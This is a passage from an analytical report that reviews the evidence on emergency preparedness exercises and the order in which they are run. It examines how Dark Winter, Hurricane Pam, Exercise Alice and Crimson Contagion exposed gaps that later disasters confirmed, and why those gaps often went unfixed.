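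On the other 17 measures, the groups did not differ significantly. They gave similar ratings to their personal response (4.06 and 3.94) and to their organisation's command and coordination (4.33 and 4.30). About nine in ten people in each group said their main role had been clear. People who had taken part in exercises felt better trained, but did not report that they or their organisations had performed better.

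Interviews with 21 of the Manchester responders suggest why the gap may have been so small. Some colleagues who had missed the exercises relied on those who had attended, so the benefit would have spread to both groups. The interviews also contain more specific evidence than the ratings. One clinician had learned to leave operating theatre space for head injuries and said this changed which patients went to surgery that night. Others had fixed basic problems with the blood supply after the exercise. Most importantly, one responder said nobody would have chosen to follow the new distribution plan if Socrates had not given them confidence in it.

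Skryabina and colleagues call their results "strong objective evidence", which is too generous. The survey opened more than two months after the bombing, relied on whoever chose to answer, and included only 13 people who had attended Elsa. Three of the five authors had worked for the government department that delivered the exercises, although not on the delivery teams. The use of the new plan is still persuasive, because it was a specific decision that affected the whole response, and someone involved could explain how the exercise had led to it.

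### Are the weaknesses real?

Exercises have a better record of finding faults. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) describes 31 tabletop exercises that RAND, a policy research organisation, and its partners ran with health departments in 13 American states between 2003 and 2006. About half of the scenarios involved smallpox. Nearly every department had trouble investigating the outbreak, communicating, deciding who was in command, and finding space and staff for a surge of patients. Most had a plan of some kind for opening extra treatment sites, but these plans failed under modest scrutiny. One participant said that they had pop-up tents and beds but nobody to staff them.

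In *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues (2010) evaluated 38 exercises from a Harvard School of Public Health programme and reported much the same weaknesses: unclear leadership, poor risk communication, limited surveillance and laboratory capacity, and inadequate planning for surges. Because the same faults appeared in dozens of exercises across two programmes, a badly written scenario or one official's nerves are unlikely to explain them.

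Dausey and colleagues advise planners to agree on a few issues beforehand and build the scenario around them, so the organisers may have found partly what they were looking for. But some of the details would have been hard to plan. In a few places, for example, police officers were surprised to learn that they were responsible for taking samples to the laboratory.

Dausey and colleagues also noticed that health departments kept identifying gaps that earlier exercises or real emergencies had already exposed. The departments had not fixed them because they lacked the time or did not know how. The repeated findings strengthen the case that the gaps were real, but those departments did not need another exercise to discover them. HSEEP's improvement plans are supposed to prevent gaps from going unfixed. A department that doesn't carry out its corrections will gain little from a more complex exercise,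 whatever order it runs its exercises in.

Researchers know much less about the weaknesses that exercises miss, because they can find these only by comparing an exercise with a later emergency. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, a 2026 map of public evidence on health security in Europe, suggests that such comparisons are rarely possible. In its section on exercises, learning and recovery, 7 of the 21 observations included evidence from completed exercises and only one included evidence from a real event.

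### What one type finds and another misses

The Manchester survey allows a rough comparison between a discussion-based and an operations-based exercise on the same plan. Of the 13 respondents who had attended the tabletop exercise, five (38 percent) said it had made a difference to their ability to respond. Of the 28 who had attended Socrates, the operations-based exercise, 24 (86 percent) said the same. The comparison is biased against the tabletop exercise, which was mainly for commanders, because 70 percent of the survey's respondents had done operational work. Skryabina and colleagues considered the sample too small for a detailed analysis by exercise type.

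Still, Socrates could add a test of whether a hospital can treat the casualties it agrees to take. In a discussion, it can accept its share in one sentence, but in real time staff have to find out whether radiology can scan them, whether the blood arrives and which patient gets the next operating theatre.

A discussion is better than a full-scale exercise at exposing problems that involve several organisations or take weeks to develop. In the RAND exercises, participants realised that some nurses and security officers worked at several institutions, so a count of available staff might include them more than once. A full-scale exercise at one hospital would probably miss this, because those nurses would still turn up. Participants also disagreed about when a local department should hand control to the state, and local officials generally expected federal experts to arrive fairly quickly. Some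 scenarios covered days or weeks, which would be very expensive to act out.

A more realistic exercise does not necessarily reveal more. Socrates used the Emergo Train System, which uses whiteboards to represent the incident site and hospital departments, and symbols for casualties, staff and equipment. Staff made decisions under time pressure and with limited resources, but the exercise did not need actors or smoke. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, reviewed 36 studies and concluded that such exercises were about as good as live ones at identifying gaps in plans and resources and at clarifying roles.

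That conclusion rests on a comparison of only six studies of Emergo-type exercises with 30 studies of live exercises run by different people, in different places and for different purposes. None of the Emergo-type exercises focused on decontamination, distributing stockpiles or responding to an outbreak, and Ratwatte and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies. If their conclusion is right, some organisations could stop at a functional exercise and learn most of what a full-scale one would teach them. However, since 2016 British policy has no longer allowed hospitals to use an Emergo exercise to meet the requirement for a live one.

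Advance notice can also hide weaknesses. A hospital that knows the date of an exercise can bring in its best people and have the plan open on the desk. Waxman, Chan and colleagues (2017) argued in *Assessing and Improving Hospital Mass-Casualty Preparedness* that mass-casualty exercises tend to be choreographed, scheduled events that offer limited insight, and they studied a no-notice exercise instead. HSEEP's categories don't distinguish between announced and unannounced exercises, but an unannounced drill might reveal more about a hospital's readiness than a full-scale exercise that staff have had six months to prepare for.

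### Why the measurements are weak

Many researchers sort the results of training using the Kirkpatrick model, which has four levels: whether participants liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether the organisation got better results. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to 13 studies, only one of which was a randomised trial. Ten studies measured reactions, ten learning, two behaviour and three results, with some measuring several levels. The review also found that researchers use the name "tabletop exercise" for quite different activities, from practising a casualty-sorting procedure to testing how whole agencies coordinate. A comparison of tabletops with drills may therefore combine different activities under each name.

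Participants' reactions are easy to collect and usually favourable. After the pandemic exercises described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85 percent of participants who completed evaluations in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a health emergency. They may well have been, but they said so at the end of the exercise, before any emergency had tested them. The Manchester findings are a reason for caution, because people there who felt better trained rated their own performance nearly the same as everyone else did.

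Few studies of preparedness exercises use control groups. Dausey and colleagues had the impression that health departments improved considerably over the years of their project, but they never ran exercises with the same department twice. They therefore could not rule out that the later departments were more capable to begin with, although they doubted it.

The people who judge an exercise often have a stake in it. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise. In nine of the 15, the lessons about good design came at least partly from the authors' own reflections or recommendations, and several of those authors had developed the exercise. Only two studies gave enough information to satisfy every item on the reviewers' quality checklist. HSEEP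 has a similar weakness, since the participating organisations meet to discuss the draft after-action report before it becomes final, when they can correct errors but also soften criticism.

Even an independent evaluator would need to know what a good performance looks like. Dausey and colleagues noted that public health lacked an evidence base for defining one, and Skryabina, Riley and Amlôt later pointed to a shortage of reliable, validated tools for evaluating exercises. The way organisers run an exercise also affects the result. If a facilitator stops a group that is making a mistake and helps it think again, the group may learn more, but the evaluators can no longer tell what it would have done alone. Dausey and colleagues add that participants may be tired by the later stages of a scenario, so fatigue from the exercise may make a department seem bad at managing a long outbreak.

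Computers can record behaviour in much more detail. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) analysed 76 learners in 23 teams who worked through simulated incidents on a platform that logged their actions and emails. The study examined what predicted whether a team would complete a task, such as investigating a suspicious connection. One possible predictor was how closely the kind of thinking in the team's emails matched the kind the task required, on a scale from remembering facts to creating something new.

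Each step up a three-point scale of mismatch reduced a team's odds of completing the task by about 35 percent, but the factors in that model explained only 4 percent of the variation in success. The researchers also counted a missing email as the worst mismatch, so the measure partly reflects whether a team wrote to anyone at all. A model that used the text of the emails and the activity logs predicted success better. Given one completed and one uncompleted task, it would rank the completed one higher about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Different teams worked on the same tasks, so some of that accuracy may come from recognising which tasks were easy.

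This is an improvement on asking people how they feel, and it could help instructors spot a struggling team. But it predicts success only within the exercise. Nobody followed the teams into a real cyberattack or compared them with teams that had trained in another way. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 exercises with 743 participants on the same platform, and its lessons come from feedback questionnaires and discussions among instructors. Even with more participants, that kind of evidence doesn't show whether they would handle a real incident better.

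### Testing the order

Trials that randomly assign organisations to tabletop or operations-based exercises are hard to find, and there seem to be none that compare one order with another. In the Manchester survey, five of the eight respondents who went to both exercises, in the order HSEEP would recommend, said that Socrates had made a difference, compared with 19 of the 20 who went only to Socrates. If the tabletop exercise had prepared people to get more out of Socrates, the proportion should have been higher among those who went to both. But the numbers are far too small to support a conclusion, and the people who went to both may have had different jobs from those who went only to Socrates.

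Three of the four Swiss pharmacies reversed part of the sequence by creating a disaster plan only after their first full-scale exercise. The fourth used the exercise to improve an existing plan. This shows that an organisation can start with a full-scale exercise and still make progress, perhaps because an uncomfortable exercise motivates people to write a plan. It doesn't show that this is the best way to start, since a one-day workshop might have produced the same plans for much less money.

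A proper test would have to separate the order of the exercises from the amount of practice. An organisation that had completed all seven types would probably outperform one that had held a single drill, even if the order made no difference. In a simple design, organisations would hold the same tabletop and functional exercises in a randomly assigned order, with equal time between them for corrections. Another group could hold two functional exercises, to test whether the tabletop exercise contributes anything. Several months later, all of them would face the same unannounced exercise on a new scenario, scored by outside evaluators who did not know which exercises each organisation had held or in what order.

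The trial would need to be fairly large. Scores in the second Swiss exercise varied by about 7 percentage points around the average. If that is typical, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two orders would need about 31 organisations per group, by the standard formula. The two groups would hold 186 exercises, six times as many as the RAND project ran in about four years. Fire departments and county governments probably vary more than four hospital pharmacies do. If their scores varied by 15 points, each group would need about 144 organisations.

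Much of the groundwork for a trial exists. In *Enhancing Public Health Preparedness*, Shugarman, Eiseman and colleagues (2005) had experts score 37 exercises against 14 criteria and found large differences in quality, which a trial would have to even out. *Combining performance and outcome indicators can be used in a standardized way* describes two aircraft exercises, held in 2008 and 2010 with the same scenario, in which trained evaluators scored the responders' performance and recorded likely harm to patients. In *Integrating a framework for conducting public health systems research*, Hunter, Yang and colleagues (2012) built a research project into California's existing statewide exercise programme. Using an existing programme is probably the most affordable way to reach enough organisations.

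FEMA could also use the exercise reports it already receives to check whether organisations that followed the sequence did better later. This would be cheaper than a trial but less convincing, because organisations that complete a multi-year programme are likely to be the better-funded ones.

In any of these designs, evaluators would score the final exercise against a list of expected actions, as the Swiss assessors did. The results could therefore show only which order best prepares people to do things that somebody already knows how to do.

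## What happened when past exercises met a missing capability?

Even a well-run trial of that kind would provide no evidence about tasks that nobody can yet perform, so that evidence has to come from individual cases. Four exercises are documented well enough to use: Dark Winter (2001), Hurricane Pam (2004) and Crimson Contagion (2019) in the United States, and Exercise Alice (2016) in Britain. In all four, participants found something they could not do, and within four years a real attack, storm or epidemic exposed the same or a similar weakness. People remember these exercises largely for that reason, which makes them a poor sample of exercises in general, because a gap that an organisation quietly closes does not lead to a public inquiry.

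### Dark Winter and the twelve million doses

On June 22 and 23, 2001, former senior officials played the National Security Council, which advises the president in a crisis, in an exercise at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. The final script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), lists four organisations as owners of the exercise, none of them part of the government. *Operation Dark Winter*, an entry in the online database LittleSis, lists 14 participants and 60 observers.

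In the scenario, somebody had secretly released smallpox in three American states. At the first meeting, the players learned of 24 confirmed cases in Oklahoma City, according to The Vindicator's *Dark Winter*. (The newspaper wrongly says that federal officials ran the exercise.) Two more meetings followed, and the three covered 14 days of the epidemic, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) reports that by the end, the disease had reached 16,000 people in 25 states and spread to 15 other countries. The organisers call the event a tabletop exercise, while others call it a game. It had some of both, since the players made decisions under pressure but received briefings, memos and news clips that the organisers had written in advance.

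The United States had stopped vaccinating the public against smallpox in 1972, and its stockpile held 12 million doses, enough for about one American in 24. Former Senator Sam Nunn, who had played the president in the exercise, told a House hearing that summer that the doses had lasted 12 days, the outbreak had overwhelmed the medical system, and governors had used National Guard troops to close their states' borders (summarised in Cole, 2001, *Terrorism*).

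The organisers wrote the stockpile into the scenario, so the players did not discover the shortage, and anyone who knew the stockpile's size could have compared it with the population. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already ordered 40 million doses of a new vaccine in September 2000, nine months before the game, although the manufacturer was still years from delivering them. However, the Center for Health Security warns that the inputs for modelling the attack's impact were fictional, so the twelve-day figure reflects how fast an imagined outbreak used up a real stockpile.

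The players in Dark Winter did have to work out how to govern with too little vaccine. They argued, sometimes heatedly, over the roles of the states, the federal government and the military, and over how far quarantine could override civil liberties. Those arguments were probably the part of the exercise that spreadsheet calculations could not have replaced.

According to the University of Pittsburgh magazine Pitt Med, most of those who heard about the game that summer were not terribly alarmed. Soon after September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney watched videotapes of the game and asked for a briefing. Letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn, and in November the federal health department ordered another 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reports that the United States had enough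 vaccine for its whole population by the time of Atlantic Storm, a later game about smallpox.

The dates suggest that the attacks mattered more than the game. Congress heard Nunn's testimony in the summer, but the government made its large purchase only after people had died. The anthrax letters alone don't explain why it bought smallpox vaccine, though. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, and the obvious things to buy after an anthrax attack are antibiotics and anthrax vaccine. Somebody had to make the case that smallpox might come next, and Dark Winter gave the vice president a vivid version of that case. But CDC's order in 2000 shows that officials could reach the same idea without a game. Most likely, the attacks produced the money and the urgency, and the game helped steer some of the money towards smallpox, though nobody can now say how much.

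### Hurricane Pam and the unedited plan

In July 2004, FEMA used a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, to get a plan written. FEMA's press release *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) describes a five-day exercise at the State Emergency Operations Center in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, with officials from 50 parish (county-level), state, federal and volunteer organisations. CBS News reported eight days and 270 experts, and the draft plan's dates, July 16 to 23, also span eight days.

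The fictional Hurricane Pam was a slow-moving Category 3 storm with sustained winds of 120 miles an hour and up to 20 inches of rain. Its storm surge topped the levees around New Orleans. More than a million people evacuated, and the storm destroyed between 500,000 and 600,000 buildings. These figures were based on work by the National Weather Service, the Army Corps of Engineers and the hurricane centre at Louisiana State University, and had a much firmer basis than those for the spread of smallpox in Dark Winter.

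Accounts differ on what kind of exercise it was. IEM, the contractor that designed it, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the goal was a functional exercise that would drive the writing of plans. CBS News called it a tabletop. Fontenot (2006), who had been chief of planning at Louisiana's emergency office, called it a planning exercise in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*. In HSEEP's terms it was mostly a workshop. According to another statement to the committee, money and time were short, so the organisers chose "planning workshops" on particular topics and used the storm to frame the discussion. Participants were to establish how much a response would require, and a plan would follow from that.

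Officials knew before the Hurricane Pam exercise that Louisiana lacked such a plan. They had begun asking for federal help with one in 1999 because they expected a catastrophic hurricane to overwhelm state and local agencies. FEMA took nearly five years to fund the work. IEM won the contract on May 24, 2004, met federal and state officials within 18 hours of learning it had won, and gathered the participants in Baton Rouge less than eight weeks later.

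The workshops also produced the draft plan they were meant to. The project originally aimed to have a draft by the end of July, and IEM's *Southeast Louisiana Catastrophic Hurricane Functional Plan* (2004) is dated August 6, two weeks after the participants left. But IEM marked it as a draft, warned readers not to treat it as official policy, and noted that nobody had edited the plans for format, content or clarity.

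Hurricane Katrina struck on August 29, 2005, almost 13 months later. According to the Sun Journal (2005), the Pam planners were still working on a yearlong project and took no part in preparing for the real storm. Officials had never put the plan into effect. This mattered for at least one question, whether the federal government could act before anyone asked it to. The draft expected it to do so and allowed for sending people and equipment ahead of the normal requests. After Katrina, White House officials defended themselves by saying that Louisiana and New Orleans had not given FEMA full control of disaster relief. The Pam participants had addressed that dispute in their draft a year earlier, but the draft had no authority.

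The scenario overestimated the death toll. The planners projected 61,290 deaths, about six times the number that the mayor of New Orleans feared in the days after Katrina, and the real toll was below 2,000. Engineers could calculate the flood from the height of the levees, but the number of deaths depended on how many people left and how many of the rest were rescued. A planner relying on Pam would have built far too many morgues but would have had a reasonable starting point for sizing the shelters.

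The five-year wait for money is partly to blame for the delay, but the textbook sequence would not have been much faster. If Louisiana had started planning a tabletop exercise on the day IEM finished the draft, and had followed the model timelines that DHS later published, the tabletop would have taken place in January 2005 and its final report would have appeared in March. The first operations-based exercise on the plan would have come in October, more than a month after New Orleans flooded.

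In January 2006, a Senate committee held a hearing, published as *Senate Hearing 109-403*, to examine which lessons officials had and hadn't learned from Pam. Later that year, Congress changed FEMA's duties through the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act. As with the smallpox vaccine, the large change came after a real disaster.

### Exercise Alice and the question of quarantine

Exercise Alice came closest to involving a capability that the participants' own country lacked. It took place in London on 15 February 2016 and concerned Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by a coronavirus. By then, the World Health Organization had received reports of about 1,650 cases and nearly 600 deaths. Davies (2016), then England's Chief Medical Officer, explained in her invitation that she had commissioned the one-day tabletop exercise because of the recent outbreak in South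 Korea.

*The report on Exercise Alice* (Public Health England, 2016) lists 43 attendees: 32 participants, 6 observers and 5 people who ran the event. The participants came from the Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England, the agency then responsible for protecting the country from infectious disease. Nobody from local government took part. The stated aim was to "confirm a shared understanding" of England's capabilities and resources for managing MERS cases, which assumes that those capabilities existed.

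In the scenario, 60 people return to England from a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia. Ten days later, three of them arrive at three different hospitals with what looks like flu. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. The participants worked through this in two sessions, using written updates to the scenario, and after each session they met the Chief Medical Officer to agree on a coordinated response.

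Participants agreed on who would be in command, how to treat patients and how to control infection in hospitals, but disagreed about what to do with people who had been near a patient and might be infected. Public Health England called this by far the most controversial and wide-ranging subject of the day. Participants used "quarantine" and "self-isolation" interchangeably, although most understood quarantine to be enforced and self-isolation to be voluntary. Some thought enforcement was impractical and legally doubtful.

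The most practical suggestion was for people to stay at home with a leaflet and daily contact from health protection staff. Others suggested hotels, as in South Korea, or dedicated sites that would keep patients and equipment together. One participant pointed out that the authorities might have no legal right to hold people there. The group also realised that isolation in the community would need social care support, and that some contacts would still need dialysis or maternity care. They did not settle the matter, but asked for an options plan weighing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation for different kinds of contact.

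Contact tracing raised more basic problems. The NHS participants noted that Public Health England had no systematic way to sample people in the community. Nobody could identify which professional was qualified to decide whether a contact without symptoms could stay at home. The group wanted a live database of contacts, a list of answers to questions contacts would ask, and a better definition of a high-risk contact. The existing definition was someone who had spent more than 15 minutes face to face with a confirmed patient who had symptoms, in a household or other closed setting.

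Twenty-one of the 32 participants returned a feedback form, and all 21 agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim. The exercise also produced 12 actions, including the options plan, a briefing paper on South Korea and a laboratory procedure that could be scaled up. The "Action allocation" column in the report's table of actions contains no names.

### What became of Alice's twelve actions

Nobody ever filled that column in. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, found that the Department of Health, which had commissioned the exercise, was responsible for allocating the actions but did not. Neither the South Korean briefing paper nor the quarantine plan was complete when Covid-19 arrived. The department had begun to look into how East Asian countries quarantined people, but it put the work on hold during what it called a workload prioritisation exercise, and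 the work was still on hold in 2020.

The UK Health Security Agency, which succeeded Public Health England, gave a more favourable account in *Freedom of Information requests* (2022). A requester had asked whether each of the twelve actions was complete, and for the title and date of every resulting document. The agency replied that four actions, including the protocol for clinical trials and the video on protective equipment, had been outside Public Health England's remit. It described some progress on the other eight. For example, staff had developed the laboratory procedure and used it when a traveller brought MERS to England in August 2018, a case they managed successfully.

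The two accounts conflict over the South Korean paper and the quarantine plan. On the paper, the UK Health Security Agency wrote that port screening had proved of minimal use in several outbreaks. On the plan, it said that background research had gone into its current guidance, and that it was for others to decide whether to make isolation enforceable. It gave no title or date for either document, although the request had asked for them. The Inquiry's version is therefore more convincing on these two points, and the department's most senior official accepted in evidence that not all the actions had been completed. But the 2018 case is evidence in Alice's favour, because the preparations worked for one patient and the people around them.

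Covid-19 was much larger than the outbreaks Public Health England had planned for. The agency's former chief executive told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it considered a few hundred cases "large scale" and never planned to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing. The Inquiry concluded that officials had designed the whole system for small numbers and had to build a larger one from scratch during the pandemic.

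A rough calculation shows why the size matters. If every one of Alice's 650 contacts stays at home and gets a ten-minute call each day, 14 people working eight-hour shifts can make all the calls. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people in 2015. If they had all been in isolation at once, the same calls would have needed about 350 staff. An agency can find 14 callers by cancelling some meetings, but finding 350 requires recruitment, training and a computer system. (The ten minutes are an assumption, and tracing the contacts in the first place takes longer.)

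The participants had the South Korean figure and asked for more detail about those cases, but as far as the report shows, they did not ask what would happen if England also had 17,000 contacts. The Inquiry found that this weakness was general. Before Covid-19, no exercise in any of the four UK nations tested mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown, and officials rarely asked "what if" questions of any kind. In September 2016, seven months after Alice, the health department's own board did notice that there would be significant problems if it ever had to track or quarantine thousands of people, but the work stayed on hold.

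Alice's participants largely rediscovered problems that others had documented more than a decade earlier. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 after the SARS epidemic, had drawn attention to contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment. Two years later, Britain's Health Protection Agency reported that tracing and isolation had controlled SARS in other countries even without a vaccine or a rapid test.

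Few people who had not taken part in the exercise could have continued its work. According to an answer in the UK Parliament, ministers first received the report on 1 December 2020, after a member of the public had requested it. The Local Government Association did not learn of the exercise until the autumn of 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that councils would have changed their local plans if they had known how important quarantine might be.

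The UK Covid-19 Inquiry returned to the subject in its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (November 2026). According to Hits Radio's summary, *UK Covid Inquiry*, British scientists quickly developed a reliable test in January 2020, but the country lacked coordinated laboratory capacity and had stopped widespread community testing by March. People also found it harder to follow the isolation rules because they had too little financial and practical support. The finding about support resembles what someone at Alice had said about social care.

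### Crimson Contagion and its unusual order

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, the largest of the four exercises, over eight months in 2019. The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (HHS, 2020) lists four events, and the slides in *Public Health Preparedness Successes* (Shields and Shipman-Amuwo, 2019) confirm their order.

| Date (2019) | Event | Who took part |
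|---|---|---|
| January 23–24 | Tabletop exercise | HHS staff |
| April 10 | Tabletop exercise | Chicago, Illinois, HHS and regional federal partners |
| May 14–15 | Seminar | National Security Council, federal agencies and the participating jurisdictions |
| August 13–16 | Functional exercise | 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 74 local health bodies, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private partners |

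HHS held the seminar third, after two tabletop exercises, although FEMA's order puts it first. The series had no workshop, game or drill. Each event had different participants, and of the 12 states, only Illinois had taken part in one of the tabletops, so the other 11 still started with the seminar.

The scenario was a new strain of bird flu, H7N9, which tourists carry home from China. Doctors detect the first US case in Chicago, and the functional exercise starts 47 days later. Forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital treatment and 586,000 to die. More than 35 operations centres opened for the four-day exercise, and a simulation cell played the absent states and companies.

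Participants had the most trouble working out who was in charge. A 2016 presidential directive allows an agency other than FEMA to lead the response to an unusual threat, and federal plans name HHS as the lead for a pandemic. But the directive gives HHS no means to assign tasks to other departments or to pay them. A 2003 directive gives the coordinating role to the Secretary of Homeland Security. During the exercise, some officials did not know whether their orders would come from HHS or FEMA, and each agency sent its own briefings to the White House.

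Officials thought they had dealt with this beforehand. At an earlier 90-minute tabletop, senior officials had agreed that HHS would lead, and the seminar in May confirmed it. But they understood the agreement differently. Some took HHS to be the sole lead, while others thought it would lead on medical matters and FEMA would handle everything else. HHS reports that these interpretations surfaced in the run-up to August, and that the participants adopted the second one and ran into difficulties with it. This is good evidence for the value of the functional exercise, since two rounds of discussion had left the ambiguity in place. It also reflects poorly on the seminar, which is meant to clarify authorities.

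Funding was also a problem. Participants put the cost of making vaccines alone at $6.2 billion, and HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion in new money as soon as a pandemic strain appeared. It had no fund of that size and would have to ask Congress, which could take two months or more, while other countries bought up the available supplies. HHS recommended a $10 billion contingency fund. States had similar problems on a smaller scale. Illinois and Chicago asked for permission to spend existing grants on the response and received it verbally but not in writing, so they could not use the money. Colorado asked for guidance and never got any.

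HHS concluded that the United States lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough of almost anything a flu pandemic would require, including vaccines, drugs, masks, needles and syringes. It expected that imports would not fill the gap, because every other country would want the same things. Federal participants were unsure how they could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to get more. The states also struggled to request supplies. Three of the 12 reported during the exercise that they did not understand how the federal government would distribute its stockpile, and nearly all 12 said so at the meeting afterwards.

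A functional exercise does not involve making masks, so nobody observed a factory falling short. The finding on manufacturing must have come from what participants and evaluators already knew, and the Department of Health and Human Services says the exercise "confirmed" the main gaps. The department had designed the series because the 2009 flu pandemic and the outbreaks of Ebola and Zika had shown how poorly prepared the government was for emergencies that FEMA did not lead. The confusion over disaster law had also occurred at earlier events. Most of the new information was in the details, such as the two meanings of "lead".

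An exercise's findings also depend on whose performance the evaluators are judging. A month after the exercise, Shields and Shipman-Amuwo, both from Chicago's health department, presented a list of ten local successes, including the deployment of protective equipment. Their areas for improvement included communication and technical problems. The deployment was a success by local standards, since Chicago had a procedure for distributing equipment and its staff carried it out. Nobody in Chicago was responsible for the shortage of factories, and it does not appear on the list.

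### From after-action report to pandemic

HHS had almost no time to act on any of this. The official in charge signed the covering message on December 9, 2019, the report is dated January 2020, and CDC confirmed the country's first case of Covid-19 that month. The department had known about much of the problem since 2009, which is a fairer criticism than its failure to build factories in six weeks.

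The pandemic also showed that some of the findings were too pessimistic. HHS had thought a nationwide emergency declaration was unlikely under the Stafford Act, the law that opens FEMA's disaster fund, but President Trump issued one on March 13, 2020. Congress approved $8.3 billion that month, less than two weeks after the White House first asked for money. The warning about supplies was accurate. Hospitals across the country ran short of masks that spring, and even in an emergency, factories can't be built as quickly as a law can be passed or a declaration signed.

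The scenario was easier in one respect than the pandemic that followed. The imaginary flu responded to an existing class of antiviral drugs, and the government had a stockpiled vaccine that did not match the virus but could serve as a first dose. Participants therefore spent part of their time on how to share out the drugs and vaccine. In early 2020 there was no vaccine of any kind against the new coronavirus and no drug known to work.

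### Discovery or follow-through?

| Exercise | Main gap | Did anyone know beforehand? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | Too little of a known resource, smallpox vaccine | Yes, CDC had ordered more in 2000 | A much larger order, after the anthrax attacks |
| Hurricane Pam | No plan for a catastrophic flood | Yes, officials had asked for help since 1999 | A draft that was not in force when Katrina struck |
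| Exercise Alice | No agreed way to isolate contacts, and no means of tracing large numbers | Partly, from an exercise in 2003 | Preparations for small outbreaks; quarantine work on hold |
| Crimson Contagion | Contradictory authority, no ready money, too few factories | Mostly, from earlier outbreaks and exercises | A report issued as Covid-19 began |

These four cases exposed missing plans, contradictory plans and shortages of known resources. None is a clear example of a missing capability that nobody had described. Alice comes closest, but the participants knew that South Korea had quarantined thousands of people the year before, so the capability England lacked was already known elsewhere.

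Past exercises failed to get gaps closed more often than they failed to find them, usually because the people who found a gap had no power to close it. Dark Winter's sponsors were private organisations. IEM could write a plan for Louisiana but not adopt one. The Alice report noted that its lessons were not necessarily the position even of the agency that produced it, and suggested that others review them. HHS needed money from Congress and authority from the White House. HSEEP's improvement plans work well if the party responsible for a correction takes part, as when Central City has to replace its own duty officer's password.

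A bigger exercise does not solve this problem. Eight months after Alice, Britain held Exercise Cygnus, which tested its response to pandemic flu over three days with more than 950 participants. It led to the clear conclusion that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020, work on 14 of its 22 lessons was still incomplete. Ministers knew about Cygnus, and officials had set up a board to act on it, but the board did not meet for a year while the government prepared to leave the European Union without a deal.

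Real emergencies have led to new capabilities more often than exercises have. The United States bought smallpox vaccine for everyone after the anthrax letters. South Korea expanded its isolation wards and laboratory network after MERS, and according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry it could detect and isolate Covid-19 cases quickly in January 2020. Britain examined MERS in an exercise, which produced a list of actions. The comparison isn't quite fair to exercises, though, because South Korea learned by going through an epidemic, and exercises are meant to let a country learn without one.

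The exercises themselves share the blame with poor follow-through. If the Department of Health had completed all of Alice's actions by 2018, England would have had a plan for isolating contacts, a paper on South Korea and a live database. These would have helped, but officials would have based them on a scenario with 50 patients, and none of the twelve actions involved planning for 50,000.

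## What can a discussion discover, and what can it not?

Any participant in Exercise Alice could have asked what England would do about 50,000 patients instead of 50. People have long disagreed about whether discussion reliably brings out such questions, and most of those who have argued about it design games for the military. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses a standard definition of a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare that involves no activity by actual forces. Most wargames are therefore discussion-based exercises by HSEEP's definitions, and much of what their designers have learned also applies to exercises for floods and epidemics.

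### Where the questions come from

A plan can stay vague until somebody has to act on it. Suppose Central City's plan for an ammonia leak requires officials to warn "affected residents", and a player in the game decides to keep people in the path of the vapour indoors and send everyone else away. The police captain asks which streets are in the path. The fire department's handheld detectors only measure the air around whoever is holding them, and the weather forecast covers the whole county, so nobody at the table can say which streets the cloud is over at that moment. The players have described a capability they need but don't have, and no target or evaluation guide had mentioned it. The audience at a seminar on the same plan would probably not have questioned the phrase, because they wouldn't have had to choose the streets.

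A Cold War RAND memorandum on a series of political and military games similarly claimed that gaming could help military planners anticipate what decision-makers would need in a crisis.

Other gaps appear only when two people combine what they know. Central City's fire chief knows that staying indoors protects people only if the building's ventilation is off. The school caretaker knows that a contractor in another town controls the school's fans. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they mean that the classrooms could fill with ammonia while people follow the order to stay indoors. The health departments in RAND's exercises did something similar when they noticed that several institutions were counting on the same nurses. CNA's *What Extraordinary Games Are Actually About* (2025), a leaflet from a research organisation that designs games, lists combining participants' knowledge and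 uncovering unknowns among the real purposes of gaming.

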